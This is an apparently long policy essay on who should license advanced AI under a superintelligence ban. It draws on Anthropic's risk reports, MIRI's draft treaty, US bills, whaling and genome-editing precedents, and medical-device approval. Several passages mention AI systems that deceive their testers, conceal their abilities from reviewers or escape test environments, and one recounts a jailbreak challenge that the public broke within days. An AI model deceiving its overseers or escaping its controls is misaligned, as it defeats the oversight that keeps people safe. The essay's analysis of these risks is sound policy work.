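AI companies have started to publish documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would, without anyone asking it to, take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating, though not with all of the reasoning. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

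These reports show that a developer can state its assumptions and evidence in enough detail for outsiders to dispute particular steps, which is more than a table of test scores allows. They also show that a company can treat uncertainty about its own product as a reason for caution. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make biological or similar weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards.

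The reports do not show that either model would have passed an approval test. A rating of "very low" cannot be compared with a numerical limit. Anthropic chose which threats to consider, ran most of the tests and controlled what the outside reviewers could see. Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months when the report on it appeared, so a worse rating could not have stopped the release.

Anthropic reasoned in part that the models were not capable enough to carry out a long and harmful plan without getting caught. That may well have been true, but the argument becomes less convincing as models get stronger. The public also learns little from it about the more powerful systems that a company keeps for its own use. A licensing body could make better use of reports like these if it chose the threats itself, tested the model directly and received the report before deciding.

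## Scientific consensus and public consent as approval tests

The law has to specify whom a developer must convince that its system is safe. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people had signed the statement by mid-2026.

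Signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", in a comment that Hardin reprints, and said it only proposed to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions are defensible, because the text would forbid superintelligence today but leaves open how hard the two conditions are to meet, and therefore how long the ban would last.

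### Agreement about a system or about a method

Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is partly a prediction about how developers will behave. They could accept that a control method works and still expect a hurried company to apply it badly. Lifting the prohibition would free every developer at once, so scientists would have to agree that even careless developers would proceed safely, unless other rules restrained them.

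A consensus that one system is safe would work like a licence. Experts might agree that a particular research agent can run in a particular data centre, but their agreement would not cover the next agent. A consensus that a method works would be more like a categorical exemption, because anyone who used the method correctly could go ahead. This would save a lot of reviewing, but it is harder to justify, because a method that had kept fifty research agents under control might fail with the first one able to deceive its testers.

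Ball doubts that scientists could reach either kind of agreement under a ban. In *Superintelligence*, a debate with Tegmark on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in late 2025, he argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe. He feared that if only one authorised group could do that, it would become a monopoly, perhaps a global cartel of governments.

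Tegmark replied that the law would not need to define superintelligence. A company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that the harms were small enough, as drug makers do. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technologies. This test differs from the one in the Statement his institute published, because a small panel could approve a system without a broad consensus in the field, even if most scientists thought the system dangerous.

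The answer also depends on what the experts are asked. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a council that would forecast, for example, how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the restrictions. Governments might resist being bound by that forecast, because they could be more or less cautious than the council or care more about unemployment. They could instead give the council a list of technical problems to judge, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

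A narrower question is easier to answer, but developers can pass the test with an unsafe system. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a guarded AI system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council that judged the system safe after the first round would have been wrong despite having good evidence.

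### Whose agreement, and how much

AI researchers are currently far from consensus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that Scher and colleagues cite, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. So at most 62% put the risk below 10%, a level far higher than any licensing body would accept. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

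AI has advanced enormously since then, and opinions may have shifted. But in 2026 Finke still expected that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and remedies would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He thinks views will converge as the risks become clearer.

The result would also depend on who is asked. Suppose approval requires 80 votes from a panel of 100 experts, 30 of whom work for AI companies. If those 30 all vote yes, approval needs only 50 of the other 70 votes, or 71%. If the law excludes company staff and keeps the 80% requirement, approval needs 56 of the 70. Excluding company staff removes a conflict of interest, but they know the most about unreleased models. Experts who chose to work on AI safety because they were worried about AI may be inclined to vote no.

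A vote count also leaves out the reasons for dissent. Approval by 90 members of a 100-member panel is fairly reassuring if the other ten voted no out of general pessimism, but not if they have found a way for the system to escape. The rules could therefore require the panel to answer each specific technical objection in writing before its vote counts.

### Measuring public buy-in

When it launched the Statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults. Hardin reports that 64% wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to count everyone outside the 5%, including people who might accept fairly rapid development under some regulation.

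With a sample of 2,000, random error is only about two percentage points, so the wording matters more. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes the 64% as people who wanted no superhuman AI until somebody had "proven" it safe. The institute's summary also counts people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Requiring scientific agreement, requiring proof of safety and permanently banning development are three different policies, and a legislature could not tell from the combined figure how many people supported each.

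British respondents gave similar answers. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,300 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. About 60% favoured banning the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

These polls measure support for a ban, and opposing a ban is not the same as consenting to a particular superintelligence. To consent, people would need to know roughly what the system could do, who would control it, and what might happen to their jobs. Legislators could then test for consent with a referendum, a vote of their own, or repeated polls with fixed wording. An international ban also raises the question of which countries' publics must consent, since a system approved by American voters but rejected by Indian voters would still affect both. Finke notes that most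 countries have little polling on the subject.

Companies would also try to change public opinion. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (AI about as capable as people), or the public would not let the company build it. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, but a poll taken after a billion-dollar advertising campaign might mainly reflect the campaign's influence.

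Scientists and the public could also disagree, and under the Statement either group could keep the ban in place. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of 5,410 US adults.

### MIRI's conditions and the dispute over an exit

In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. They suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include a research field that has been solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) for years, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project. Governments could add conditions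 on unemployment or the concentration of power.

The treaty's articles contain none of these conditions. Under Articles XIV and XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty lasts indefinitely, the parties review it every three years, and the Executive Council can amend it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore lift the restrictions without a scientific consensus, or keep them after scientists had reached one. The articles also give the public no vote, although the Statement calls for public consent.

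Critics argued in online forums that the draft treaty has no exit plan. They would prefer governments to let developers train gradually stronger models under close supervision, and to use those models for safety research. Defenders replied that the treaty's governing body could start approving projects when developers produced credible safety cases, and that more detailed conditions written now would be guesses. The critics answered that the world would then be following their plan anyway, after a delay that had held back safety research. One of them added that such regimes often broke down in war games.

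The draft has a procedure for ending the restrictions, as its defenders say, but no test. The critics' better argument is that researchers would struggle to build a years-long record of aligning very capable systems if nobody could train one. The treaty lets officials permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, which would help, but the more freely they used that power, the closer they would come to the supervised development that the critics want.

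### A deadline instead of a condition

Finke examined how eight international agreements end, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None includes criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. Several allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a country's supreme interests, a clause the United States used to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

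He then grades ways of relaxing an AI agreement. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks the risk poorly, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety research and society's preparedness tracks the risk best but has little precedent.

His recommendation combines the two. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and the governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. MIRI's draft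 requires twelve months' notice and requires the departing country to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

Waiting five years would let the organisation see how the restrictions affect safety research before it writes the test. But under Finke's plan the restrictions lapse unless the parties agree to extend them, whereas under the Statement or MIRI's treaty the ban continues if nobody can agree. A government that wanted the restrictions gone could apparently refuse every proposal and wait for them to expire. Drafters could avoid this by making the extension automatic unless most of the parties vote against it, though some governments might then decline to sign.

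### How genome editing lost its consensus test

Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that descendants can inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit set conditions for it much like the Statement's. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), they thought any clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

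Fourteen months later, another committee at the US academies left out the requirement for consensus. Its message, in the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), was that "caution does not mean prohibition". The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) lists ten criteria for clinical trials, including a serious disease, no reasonable alternative, credible data on risks, and follow-up over several generations. The public would have continuing input but no veto.

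The committee conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" were vague, and that opponents of editing might find the criteria strict enough to prevent every trial. Critics in *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* thought the criteria would allow editing with few limits. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that the German Ethics Council also noticed opinion had moved from treating editing as impermissible while the risks were unknown to treating it as permissible once they were known.

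The organising committee of the second summit, in November 2018, still called clinical use irresponsible, but it also declared it "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018). Its criteria included attention to societal effects but did not require consensus. Five of the twelve people who had signed the 2015 statement, including its chair, David Baltimore, were on the committee. They did not report that society had reached a consensus since then. At the same summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and the committee condemned what he had done.

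Four other members of the 2015 committee tried to bring the test back. They and fourteen colleagues proposed, in a 2019 *Nature* article with Eric Lander as lead author, that countries allow no clinical use of heritable editing for perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave about two years' notice, assessed the case openly and had broad societal consensus at home. National authorities would judge whether that consensus existed. Consensus would mean neither unanimity nor a simple majority. A third summit in 2023 still found heritable editing unacceptable "at this time", and in May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

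The experts quickly dropped the consensus test, though they never gave the technology general approval. But in December 2015 Congress had barred the US Food and Drug Administration from reviewing such trials, and the academies' criteria could not change that. If a consensus test appears only in a public statement, another committee can replace it by writing a new statement. For a superintelligence ban, lawmakers would therefore need to put the test in the statute or treaty itself and specify who may change it.

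### When scientists agreed on whaling

Scientists did agree in the case of whaling. The International Whaling Commission, whose members are governments, voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision was formally provisional, as the Commission was to complete a comprehensive assessment of whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits.

The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee had long argued about safe catches because the older methods needed biological data that nobody could measure well. So it designed the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from counts of living whales and records of past catches. The limit is lower when the count is less certain, and it is zero if a stock falls below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested the procedure in computer simulations of a century of whaling,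 including some in which the counts were biased, whalers had under-reported their past catches, or disease had struck the whales. The scientists were able to agree on a method for setting limits, and a superintelligence ban might require the same kind of agreement.

The committee recommended the procedure in 1992. When the Commission failed to adopt it the next year, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but decided to keep the limits at zero until governments agreed on a system of inspection and observation. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006, and the moratorium is still in force.

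Whaling countries saw this as unfairly changing the requirements, and some governments probably were doing that, since they opposed killing whales regardless of how many there were. But the demand for inspection was also reasonable, because the Soviet Union had concealed catches of well over 100,000 whales, and a safe limit doesn't protect whales if whalers ignore it. The scientists had worked out how many whales people could safely kill, but they had not shown that whalers would obey the limit or persuaded the public in countries such as Australia that anyone should hunt whales at all.

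Under the whaling convention, changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep them at zero. The moratorium did not mention public consent, but governments that answered to anti-whaling voters applied that test anyway. The Statement makes the test explicit, so developers know from the start that satisfying the scientists will not be enough. Norway has continued commercial whaling under a formal objection, and Japan, after years of issuing itself permits for scientific whaling, left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

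### The charge of a permanent ban in disguise

A reader commenting on thezvi's post argues that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met both of the Statement's conditions, so the ban would last "more or less forever". Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had just said never, but that "until proven safe" bothered him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the authors added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

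thezvi, who signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The Statement's wording allows this, because scientists can reach a consensus without proof. He adds that many critics think superintelligence is years away, in which case a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect them for now. That reply doesn't work for a ban with a wide safety margin. MIRI's treaty would stop training runs of a size that companies already carry out.

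Nobody applied such a test to fire or mobile phones before people used them, so the historical argument is weaker than it looks. Biologists have also ended a moratorium by agreement. They suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and at a conference in February 1975 they agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. But those experiments were small enough to contain, and the biologists did not wait for public consent. People usually come to accept a new technology by living with it, and a ban on superintelligence would prevent that.

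Some supporters would not mind if the ban turned out to be permanent. If superintelligence never becomes safe, a test that always rejects it is working correctly. Critics can fairly call the test a permanent ban in disguise only if it would also reject a safe superintelligence. The votes on whaling suggest that this can happen when some voters have already decided on other grounds. A law could guard against it by requiring the deciding body to publish, before each review, what evidence would lead it to relax the ban. Members who could not name any such evidence would at least have to admit that they wanted a permanent ban.

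## Who would grant the licence

Two bodies can apply the same approval test to the same system and reach different decisions, because they know different things and answer to different people. In most countries the developer still decides alone whether its model is safe enough. A ban could give that decision to a national agency, an international technical body, a council of governments, a government safety institute or a private certifier.

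| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see | Where an applicant can appeal | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Ministers or a president | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | Whatever the law compels developers to show | Domestic courts | The country's own developers |
| International technical body | Member governments | Member governments | Whatever members let it inspect | Usually only through a government | The members that fund it |
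| Council of states with vetoes | Each government sends its own delegate | Member governments | Official reports and members' own intelligence | Nowhere, apart from diplomacy | Members over outsiders, and existing rules over new ones |
| Government safety institute | Ministers | Taxpayers | Mostly what developers agree to show | Rarely needed while it only advises | Developers whose cooperation it needs |
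| Private certifier | Its owners, under a state licence | The developers it reviews | Whatever its contract and licence allow | The state that licensed it, or a rival certifier | Paying customers |
| Developer | Its own board | Its own investors and customers | Everything | Outsiders have no appeal | Release |

### A national agency

A national agency, such as the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill, can legally demand documents, and courts can correct its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would give similar powers to the existing Department of Commerce. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to committees of the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary of commerce would appoint an under secretary for AI security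 to write the detailed rules. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill leaves models legal by default and gives the secretary the power to stop them, rather than requiring a licence. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. Keeping a dangerous model switched off for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

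A ban could require AI developers to get a licence first, but lawmakers would still have to choose which department grants it. The Department of Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and its secretary may hesitate to stop some of the country's most valuable companies. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

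### The Senate dispute over who runs the tests

In 2026, the senators discussing a power to block AI model releases disagreed mainly about who should test the models. Stan reported in September that the negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would cover only the most advanced models, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

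A commerce secretary without test results from government staff would have to rely on whoever did the testing, so in practice the tester would often decide whether to grant the licence.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns about the talks, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). After the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In October Cantwell released her own framework, which calls for testing and outside audits before models are released, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously.

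A committee aide described one possible division of the work to Roll Call. Government experts would check whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, since this requires national security expertise. Private testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Private testers would then do part of the testing for the danger most relevant to a superintelligence ban. The framework does not yet specify who would enforce the standards or what the penalties would be.

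Democrats then won both houses of Congress, so Cantwell could chair the committee again from January 2027. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026). In a letter to both candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) had asked for "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem". He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control. Senate Democrats were debating in late November how to legislate quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The independent evaluators could still be government laboratories,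 private companies or both.

### MIRI's council and technical body

Article III of the treaty by Scher and colleagues divides power between an Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The council starts with the United States and China and can admit other countries. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspicious sites and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Council members pay for the regular budget. They can invite other countries to join a discussion and see sensitive information, but those countries cannot vote.

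Each member can veto any decision of the technical body, including carve-outs. For carve-outs, the veto guards against false approvals. But if the technical body orders a pause because an American model has begun to look dangerous during training, the United States could apparently veto the pause under the text. China's inspector could have refused to sign before the run began, but will already have signed by then. Drafters could prevent this by exempting pause orders from the veto.

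The Director-General can act without the council's prior agreement only when waiting would pose a security risk, and only to change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. If researchers discovered an algorithm that got ten times as much ability from the same compute, the Director-General could immediately cut the ceiling on training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. After thirty days the old ceiling would return unless both governments approved the new one.

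Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same order again. Both governments would have to agree to dismiss the Director-General, which gives the Director-General some protection, but both would also have to agree to a second term. The article also does not limit the emergency power to tightening the rules, although its wording suggests that the drafters had only tightening in mind.

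If the United States and China could not agree on a Director-General, the technical body would have no head, because the article does not provide for an acting one. A similar deadlock occurred at the World Trade Organization, where the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body. Since December 2019, that body has had too few members to hear any appeals.

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly, and because no AI agreement would work without both countries. Companies elsewhere might disagree. A French developer that wanted to train a large model would need signatures from inspectors from the countries where its main competitors are based. Article III gives the developer no appeal if they refuse, so it would have to ask the French government to intervene.

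### Safety institutes with the power to pause

Several governments, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let a network of these institutes pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, their information security and how they run their companies.

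The institutes already employ people who test frontier models, so governments could start licensing sooner through them than through a new international agency. But Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. The institute would have to certify safety if a ban made it a licensing body.

The institutes would have less to prove if they had a power to pause, because they would only have to show that a model is dangerous. Even this is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't show a model is dangerous. A model can answer biology questions well without being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests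 that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil, who have also proposed treaties, would put the burden on developers to provide evidence of safety. This suits a ban better, because a careful trial could take months and the model might remain in use throughout.

Ministers can also redirect an institute easily. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A bill that Cantwell co-sponsored in 2026 would establish the American centre in law, according to Roll Call, but the centre's testing standards would be voluntary.

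### Certifiers that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator to achieve them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and any that failed to achieve the outcomes would lose their licence. The proposal is meant for technologies that change faster than officials can write rules. Private regulators could also offer engineers salaries that a government cannot.

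The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. The under secretary would license independent verification organisations, and every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Act's benchmark as whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much looser test than a ban would need.

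Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have often been too lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

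A superintelligence ban could copy those reforms by having the state assign certifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act would instead have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Annual reports may not be enough in a market with so few customers. A verifier with four clients of equal size could lose a quarter of its income by reporting one of them.

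Hadfield and Clark's market also depends on the government noticing when a private regulator has failed. The government can measure smoke from a factory, but it might not learn that a private regulator had approved a dangerous superintelligence until it was too late to withdraw a licence.

### Limits in the US constitution

Mark and Scher may be right that approval regulation could survive a free-speech challenge, but its chances would depend on how the licensing body was designed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to stop a film, and must carry the burden of proof there. Licensing is attractive under a ban because the developer carries the burden of proof, but if judges treated training a model as speech, these requirements would shift that burden to the licensing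 body.

Judges have disagreed about whether software counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a licensing scheme for exporting encryption source code was unconstitutional, partly because it gave officials too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Other courts have accepted that code is partly speech but have allowed the state to regulate what it does when a computer runs it. Requiring a licence to run a huge computation therefore looks legally safer than requiring one to publish a research paper. Either requirement would be easier to defend if officials had to apply a written test and meet a deadline, but MIRI's proposal sets neither for its inspectors.

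Restrictions on research are more open to legal challenge, because explaining an algorithm is ordinary scientific speech. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Lawmakers who wanted to ban the publication of dangerous AI methods could cite the judge's order, but they could not rely on it as settled law.

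The constitution also restricts who may hold the power to license. Officials who exercise significant federal authority generally must be appointed by the president or, if Congress allows it, by a court or the head of a department. A Chinese inspector whose refusal bound an American company would have no such appointment. Congress could perhaps avoid this problem by directing an American official to refuse a licence whenever the Chinese inspector did, though the company would probably sue.

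In 2006, a federal appeals court decided a dispute over exemptions from the ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed how much the United States could use, and an environmental group argued that this decision bound the US government. The court disagreed, partly because letting an international body make American law would raise serious constitutional questions. By the same reasoning, a Director-General's emergency order might not bind American developers until Congress or a US agency adopted it. Congress could solve this in advance by telling an agency to enforce such orders, but a court might still object that Congress had delegated too much power.

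### When reviewers must agree, and when one is enough

The structure of a licensing regime affects how many dangerous AI systems get through, even if the reviewers are equally good. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of dangerous systems, and their errors are independent. If two reviewers must both approve a system, they let through 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the dangerous ones. If a licence from any one of six countries is enough, the chance that at least one approves a dangerous system is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, which is more than a hundred times as high.

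The advantage reverses for safe systems. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of them, two reviewers with vetoes would block 19%, while all six countries would refuse the same safe system only one time in a million.

Shared errors make the pair much less reliable. Suppose 2% of dangerous systems conceal their abilities well enough to fool every reviewer, each reviewer still approves 5% overall, and the other errors are independent. Both reviewers would then approve about 2.1% of dangerous systems, over eight times the earlier figure. Adding a third reviewer would reduce this only to about 2.0%. To reduce shared errors, the reviewers would need different kinds of evidence. One team might test the model's behaviour while another examined its training data and internal workings.

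Larger councils have the same weakness. In the version of MIRI's treaty with fifteen council members, ten votes are enough for a carve-out. If all fifteen judged independently with a 5% error rate, they would wrongly approve about one dangerous system in four billion. But if ten allied governments all relied on the same intelligence assessment, with the same error rate, they would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous systems. Governments can also trade votes. The United States might approve a doubtful Chinese training run in return for China's approval of an American one.

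With six separate jurisdictions, shared errors help slightly, lowering the chance that at least one approves a dangerous system from 26% to about 19% on the same assumptions. But if one of the six wrongly approved half of all dangerous systems, developers would soon learn to apply there, and its licences would affect everyone if people elsewhere could download the models.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests that an international organisation certify countries' regulation instead of individual models. Certified countries would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or sell AI chips to those countries. This would give a country with lax rules a reason to tighten them, as long as it valued that trade more than attracting AI developers.

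### Whaling permits that states issued to themselves

The commercial whaling moratorium coexisted for decades with a form of self-licensing. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government give its own nationals permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". The International Whaling Commission's scientists can comment on a proposed permit but cannot block it. The convention also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat.

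Japan issued its first permits for Antarctic research whaling in 1987, soon after the moratorium began. A second programme, JARPA II, started in 2005 and aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued in 2010. On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", and ordered Japan to revoke them.

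The court held that the purpose of a permit could not depend simply on what the issuing government believed. It asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated scientific aims. Japan had not properly examined whether it could use fewer whales or methods that did not kill them. Catches had fallen far below the targets without any change to the research goals, which suggested that the targets were larger than the science needed. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it.

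The judgment shows that an outside court can restrain a state that licenses itself, but it came 27 years after the first permits and had limited effect. Japan cancelled one Antarctic whaling season. In 2015 it excluded disputes over research on marine life from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, then issued permits under a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year.

A superintelligence ban that let each government authorise its own "safety research" would invite the same behaviour as in whaling, with higher stakes. Governments could describe almost any frontier training run as safety research, since studying a powerful model usually requires building one. Under MIRI's treaty, a government could not simply issue itself such a permit. A company that approves its own models has more freedom than Japan had, because Japan had to show its research plans to other countries'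 scientists before hunting whales.

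## How approval standards have loosened in other fields

Reviewers can make an approval test easier to pass without changing its wording. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than an amendment, which legislators would have to vote on. In other fields, reviewers have loosened tests by comparing each product only with the previous one, letting applicants do the checking, rushing to meet deadlines, getting used to warning signs, and deciding that fewer cases need review.

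Regulators are sometimes right to loosen a test because they have learned that a danger is smaller than they feared, as happened with recombinant DNA. If the change followed evidence of lower risk, the regulator was probably learning, but if it followed only pressure, a growing workload or a run of good luck, the test eroded. The evidence also has to concern the danger the test is meant to guard against. For example, a research agent's long record of correct answers about chemistry doesn't show that it will stay inside its laboratory.

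An AI licensing body could check whether its standards were loosening by logging each change in its practice and the evidence for it. It could also give its reviewers an application that their predecessors refused years ago, with the names removed. If the reviewers approved it and could not cite anything learned since the refusal to justify the approval, that would show that its standards had loosened.

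The best-documented cases of approval tests loosening come from investigations of disasters. Tests that work rarely get this kind of investigation, and some tests have become stricter over time, so these cases cannot show how common loosening is. They are more useful for showing how a test loosens and whether anyone tightened it again.

### Comparing each product with the last one

Since 1976, the makers of most moderate-risk medical devices in the United States have been able to sell a new model after showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route called 510(k) after a section of the statute. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that, with some exceptions, the process does not evaluate whether a device is safe and effective. The FDA finds only that the new device is as safe and effective as the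 older one. Nobody had individually assessed the devices on sale before 1976. From 1990, the law also let makers compare a product with a later device that had itself entered the market by comparison.

The FDA must follow its earlier clearances of medical devices, so an unsafe device can serve as the model for new ones until the agency removes it from the market. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA could not use its data systems to trace the history of its decisions.

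In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the history of DePuy's ASR implant, which had 95 devices in its family tree. According to a passage reprinted on a surgeon's blog under the same title (2018), many of the older devices used for comparison in such approvals had never been assessed for safety, and some had gone out of use because of poor clinical results. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. The implant's high rate of repeat operations became evident in the Australian joint registry after nine months. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the researchers thought a clinical trial might have caught the problem.

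*Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips of various makes. One type failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

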